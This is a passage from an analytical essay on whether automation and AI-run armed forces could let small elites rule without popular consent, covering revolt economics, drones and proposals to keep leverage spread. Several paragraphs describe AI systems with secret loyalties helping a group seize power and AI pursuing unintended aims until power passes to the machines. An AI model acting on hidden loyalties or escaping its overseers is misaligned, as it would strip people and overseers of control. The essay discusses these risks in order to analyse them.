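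*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which soldiers and police restrain a government. They may overthrow it, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, and they can refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both restraints and help a government predict unrest and stop it early. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone plotting it, because governments that kept people in these jobs might fall behind rivals that did not. Elections could continue but matter less and less.

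Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine are more concerned with work and taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that governments and companies will stop investing in people who no longer bring in money. They doubt that fear of revolt would make rulers invest in people, as it once did in Oman, because they expect AI to let rulers spot nearly every threat.

Rulers might also resist democracy harder than before. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why industrialists accepted the vote more readily than landowners. Voters could divide an estate into small farms, but they could not divide a car factory without reducing its output, and the factory's owner gained from educated workers. In an automated economy, most people might live on welfare while a few lived on investments. Taking the investors' income would disrupt production much less, and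 the investors would gain nothing from other people's schooling. They would therefore have more to fear from voters, and strikes would threaten them less. Garfinkel adds that democracy was rare for most of the five thousand years since the first states, and he would bet on its decline.

Governments might struggle to collect taxes even if they wanted to share the wealth. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines a family that pays tax on its car factory's profits, its workers' wages and what it buys. If the family switched the factory to making robots that farmed its land and cleaned its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. Carvalho also points out that a firm supplying much of a country's cognitive work could threaten to withhold it, much as workers strike. He presents the worst outcomes as a tail risk, unlikely but extreme.

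In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be. He also thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population.

In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might seize power in the first place. Plotters have always needed officers and officials to cooperate, which gives these insiders leverage. AI systems could remove that leverage by replacing them, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader or had secret loyalties. An automated elite could then appear quite suddenly in a country that still held elections.

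### Motive and chance of success

In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a revolt always succeeds. To drop that assumption, let p be the chance that it does. As before, θ is the elite's share of income and μ is the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy. If a failed revolt leaves the majority with nothing, the majority gains on average by revolting when

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

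Suppose a revolt would destroy 30 percent of the economy. If the elite takes 40 percent of income, the majority has the other 60 percent to lose, so a revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 86 percent. If the elite takes 90 percent, a chance of just over 14 percent is enough. Automation could therefore strengthen the motive for revolt while making success less likely.

The result depends on which effect is larger. If armed machines cut the chance of success to 5 percent, the elite could take up to 96.5 percent of income without making a revolt worthwhile. At a 1 percent chance, it could take up to 99.3 percent.

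The formula leaves out prison and death. Suppose people feared punishment as much as losing half of the country's income. When the elite took 90 percent, people would then need a 50 percent chance of success to justify a revolt, instead of 14 percent. If a failed revolt left them no worse off than before, even a tiny chance would justify trying.

This is an illustration, since nobody can measure p for a state that does not exist. The formula also treats the majority as one actor, which Apolte criticized in the original. But each person would still have a reason to stay at home, probably a stronger one than before, because few people want to go first against a force that never hesitates.

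### Whether cheap drones arm the weak

Drones might help rebels as much as rulers, because they are cheap and easy to hide. Smith, who had expected robots to end popular power, has since described how well cheap drones do against expensive weapons. Smith's *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* (2026) reports an estimate that drones cause about 96 percent of the casualties Ukraine inflicts on the Russian army. A small attack drone costs about $500, so 10,000 of them cost as much as one tank, at perhaps $5 million. In a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, a team of about ten Ukrainians played the enemy against a battle group of several thousand and mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in half a day.

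The battle group had made little effort to hide from drones, so the exercise mostly shows what happens to an army that has not adapted to them. An automated elite would have drones too, and probably far more of them. Ukraine made about 4 million small attack drones in a year. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Smith that China could make 4 billion. China also makes nearly all the batteries and motors that drones use, so rebels would have to smuggle in parts or buy them where the police could notice. Amodei argues that stopping an advanced drone force would take comparably powerful AI, which a population would not have.

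Recent civil wars suggest that drones can help rebels for a time. In Myanmar, rebels dropped bombs from cheap commercial drones when they overran army posts in late 2023. The army then acquired many drones and jamming equipment, and later won back some territory. Syrian rebels used home-made attack drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. But many of his soldiers had little will to fight, a weakness that an army of machines would not have.

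Rebels might win concessions without defeating the machines. A hidden group with a few dozen drones could repeatedly damage power lines and data centres. An elite that lost 10 percent of its income to sabotage each year would gain by giving away 5 percent if this ended the sabotage. However, a handful of people could continue the attacks after everyone else was satisfied, so the elite might decide it was safer to watch or confine the whole population. Sabotage also gives power to small armed groups, which ordinary people may not be able to control either.

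A revolt against an automated elite might be harder to win than the Taliban's war against the United States, which some people find encouraging because the Americans lost despite having far better weapons. The Americans wanted Afghans to accept a government, while an automated elite might want nothing from the population. Smith imagined owners living in guarded compounds while robots kept everyone else away from the farms and mines. Guarding a mine is much easier than governing the people who live around it, though a large hostile population nearby would still be dangerous.

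### What armed machines can do now

Smith reports that ground robots in Ukraine sometimes carry out assaults with no humans on the front line, but an army still needs people to hold territory, and they may hide in dugouts for months. Azhnyuk describes drones that someone can instruct by phone to fly to an area, find the enemy, bomb them and return. He sells this kind of technology, so he has a reason to describe it favourably. Even so, far fewer people may soon be able to do the work of a large army.

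Armed robots have had a much smaller role in policing. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry. A person would also have controlled the robots in San Francisco.

Automating the police may be harder than automating an army. A drone can kill someone in the street, but most police work involves other tasks, such as searching flats, questioning witnesses and carrying away protesters who sit down in the road. A ruler who wanted a functioning city would still need police officers, or machines that could do all of these tasks, although simpler machines would be enough for a ruler willing to kill everyone who disobeyed.

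### Rivals and technicians

An elite without generals or ministers could still split over money or over who should succeed an ageing leader. Successful revolts often include members of the elite, so such a split might seem the population's best chance.

A split within the elite would probably help a revolt less than it did in the past. Rival elites used to need ordinary people as voters, soldiers or strikers, and sometimes had to offer them something in return. In an automated state, a faction would try to win control of drones, data centres and chip factories, and a million supporters in the streets might add little. Popular support could still matter if the factions were evenly matched, or if some owners cared what the public thought. Otherwise, a split would be more likely to end in a coup.

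Technicians might have more leverage than the rest of the population, because somebody would presumably have to repair the machines and manage access to them, at least for some years. Like the Tehran refinery's operators, they could stop a great deal by refusing to work. But a very rich ruler could pay a few hundred technicians extremely well and watch them constantly.

### Machines that do not obey

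The argument that robots would make better enforcers than soldiers assumes that robots follow orders, which AI developers cannot yet guarantee. Developers might have trained a system to refuse an unlawful order to shoot. A system might also pursue an aim nobody intended, in which case the ruler could lose control without the population gaining any. Kulveit and colleagues warn that power could pass to AI systems in much the same way as to a small elite. A ruler who had dismissed his human officers would no longer have the people most likely to notice that he was losing control.

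If all of a regime's drones run the same software, a single flaw or stolen password could also disable the entire force within minutes or give someone else control of it, whereas human armies usually fall apart one unit at a time. A regime that looked invincible might therefore fall suddenly.

Whoever stole the password to the machines would immediately have a loyal army, without having to recruit one as the Bolsheviks did. The rebels would not need other people's help to rule, even if they had sincerely promised elections. Power would spread only if they quickly divided control of the machines, or if no single group had captured them all.

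### What it would cost to keep people quiet

An automated elite could also try to prevent a revolt by paying people. In the earlier example of a country with 100 families, the ten richest would have needed £7,000 of the country's £10,000 income to give the other ninety £78 each. If automation made the economy 20 times as large, the same payments would take 3.5 percent of income. Amodei suggests growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. At 15 percent, the economy would be 20 times as large after about 21 years.

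The saving depends on what people compare their income with. If they mainly want a decent life, £78 might satisfy them. If they compare it with what they could seize, the cost of keeping them quiet rises with the economy. A revolt that destroyed 30 percent of the larger economy would leave £140,000, or about £1,556 for each of the ninety families. They would then settle for £78 only if they thought a revolt had at most about a 5 percent chance of success. Economic growth makes it cheap to end poverty, but buying off a population that could overthrow the elite would cost much more.

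An elite that was completely safe from revolt would not need to pay anything. Carvalho sees no incentive for it to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and Smith doubted that owners with robot armies would accept taxes. But rich people sometimes give money away without being afraid of anyone. Amodei writes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. If the cost was low enough, one donor could cover it. If the ten families took the entire £200,000 and nine gave nothing, the tenth could still pay the £7,000 with 35 percent of its income, as long as the others allowed it.

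Oman kept providing welfare after the rebellion that prompted it, but the sultan still had some reason to fear unrest, and an automated elite might not. The elite's support could also end when their children inherited, or when they found another use for the land and energy that people needed. Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition for such resources could make necessities unaffordable even in a very rich economy.

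### Whether machines replace workers or soldiers first

If machines replaced soldiers and police before other workers, the economy would still need those workers, and they could strike. The government could use force against them, which failed against Iran's oil workers in 1978 but was more effective against the farm labourers at the Hacienda California. Skilled workers whom the government could not easily supervise or replace would probably have the most leverage.

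If machines replaced workers before soldiers, a general strike would achieve little, but a mutiny could still bring down the government. Soldiers might side with the public because many would have unemployed parents or siblings. To prevent a mutiny, the rulers could use their enormous revenue to pay soldiers well or hire them from abroad, as Bahrain did. Soldiers who changed sides might also keep power for themselves, as they did in Egypt and Madagascar. Other people would then benefit only if the soldiers chose to share that power.

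Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and he expects physical work to last only somewhat longer. Some office workers could therefore lose their leverage while electricians, lorry drivers and police officers still had theirs. This period would be dangerous for an elite, because there would be many angry, educated people of the kind Turchin worries about, and those who still had leverage could strike or refuse orders on their behalf.

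The time when rulers still need workers or soldiers might be short. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to push governments to automate their armed forces, and a government could turn drones built for a foreign war on its own people. A population that wanted lasting concessions would have to win them before that time ended.

### Keeping leverage in many hands

Concessions won during that time would face a severe commitment problem, because people would later lose the power to enforce them. A proposal is therefore more useful if it leaves people with something they can withhold. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence, but several partial proposals exist.

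One proposal is to give everyone a share of the capital, perhaps through a public fund like Norway's. Amodei imagines that AI companies, chip makers and related firms could be worth about $30 trillion in total. If Americans collectively owned a tenth of that, each would have about $8,800, and a 4 percent return would pay each person about $350 a year. The public would need a much larger stake to replace wages. Shareholders would also need courts that can enforce ownership, which Chinese peasants lacked when the Communist Party took back their land.

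Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that people might receive a share of computing power instead of money. This would give them little leverage if the computers were in a company's data centre, since the company could cut them off. A ruler would find it harder to take control of thousands of independent data centres that could each run powerful AI. But spreading computing power that widely might also help a small group make biological weapons, which is another of Amodei's main worries.

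Carvalho favours competition policy to keep a few companies from dominating the economy. But by his own account, elites could lose their reasons to support democracy even if the AI industry stayed competitive. Ten thousand owners with robots would have no more need for workers than ten would. Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. That would preserve workers' leverage, but any company that could save money by replacing its staff would have a reason to do so.

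Another approach is to limit how governments use autonomous force at home. Amodei fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He suggests oversight from outside the executive branch, and wants to ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. Amodei's company, Anthropic, supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so it has a commercial interest in the limits governments set.

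Requiring more people to consent to an attack on protesters can make the attack much less likely. If everyone must consent and each person has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the attack goes ahead 73 percent of the time with three people and 12 percent of the time with 20. But this works only if the ruler cannot choose all 20, since large numbers did not stop Iran's Basij from shooting. Courts or opposition parties would need to appoint some of the 20, and a ruler could ignore the consent requirement altogether if the machines could physically operate without it.

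Developers could also design the machines to refuse orders. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues argued in 2025 that AI agents should refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly want AI systems that will not assist a coup, and inspections to find hidden loyalties. If this worked, police drones would stay on the ground when a president who had lost an election ordered them to arrest the winner.

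This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, but a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law. Britain's Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and a machine that followed the law would have helped enforce that penalty. The proposal would therefore do most to prevent an illegal seizure of power in a democracy, and would do little for people already living under a dictatorship. Independent inspectors would also have to check the software regularly, because a government could retrain the machines or buy others.

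The public may have more bargaining power now than it will later. Amodei warns billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will eventually get a bad one "designed by a mob". That warning has force only while a mob could still impose one. He also thinks that bans on data centres do not address the real problems with AI. He may be right about water use, but companies still need permission to build, and voters can refuse it. So far, voters have mostly used that power to keep data centres out of their own towns. They could also demand public ownership or limits on armed machines in return for permission, though probably only if many towns acted together.
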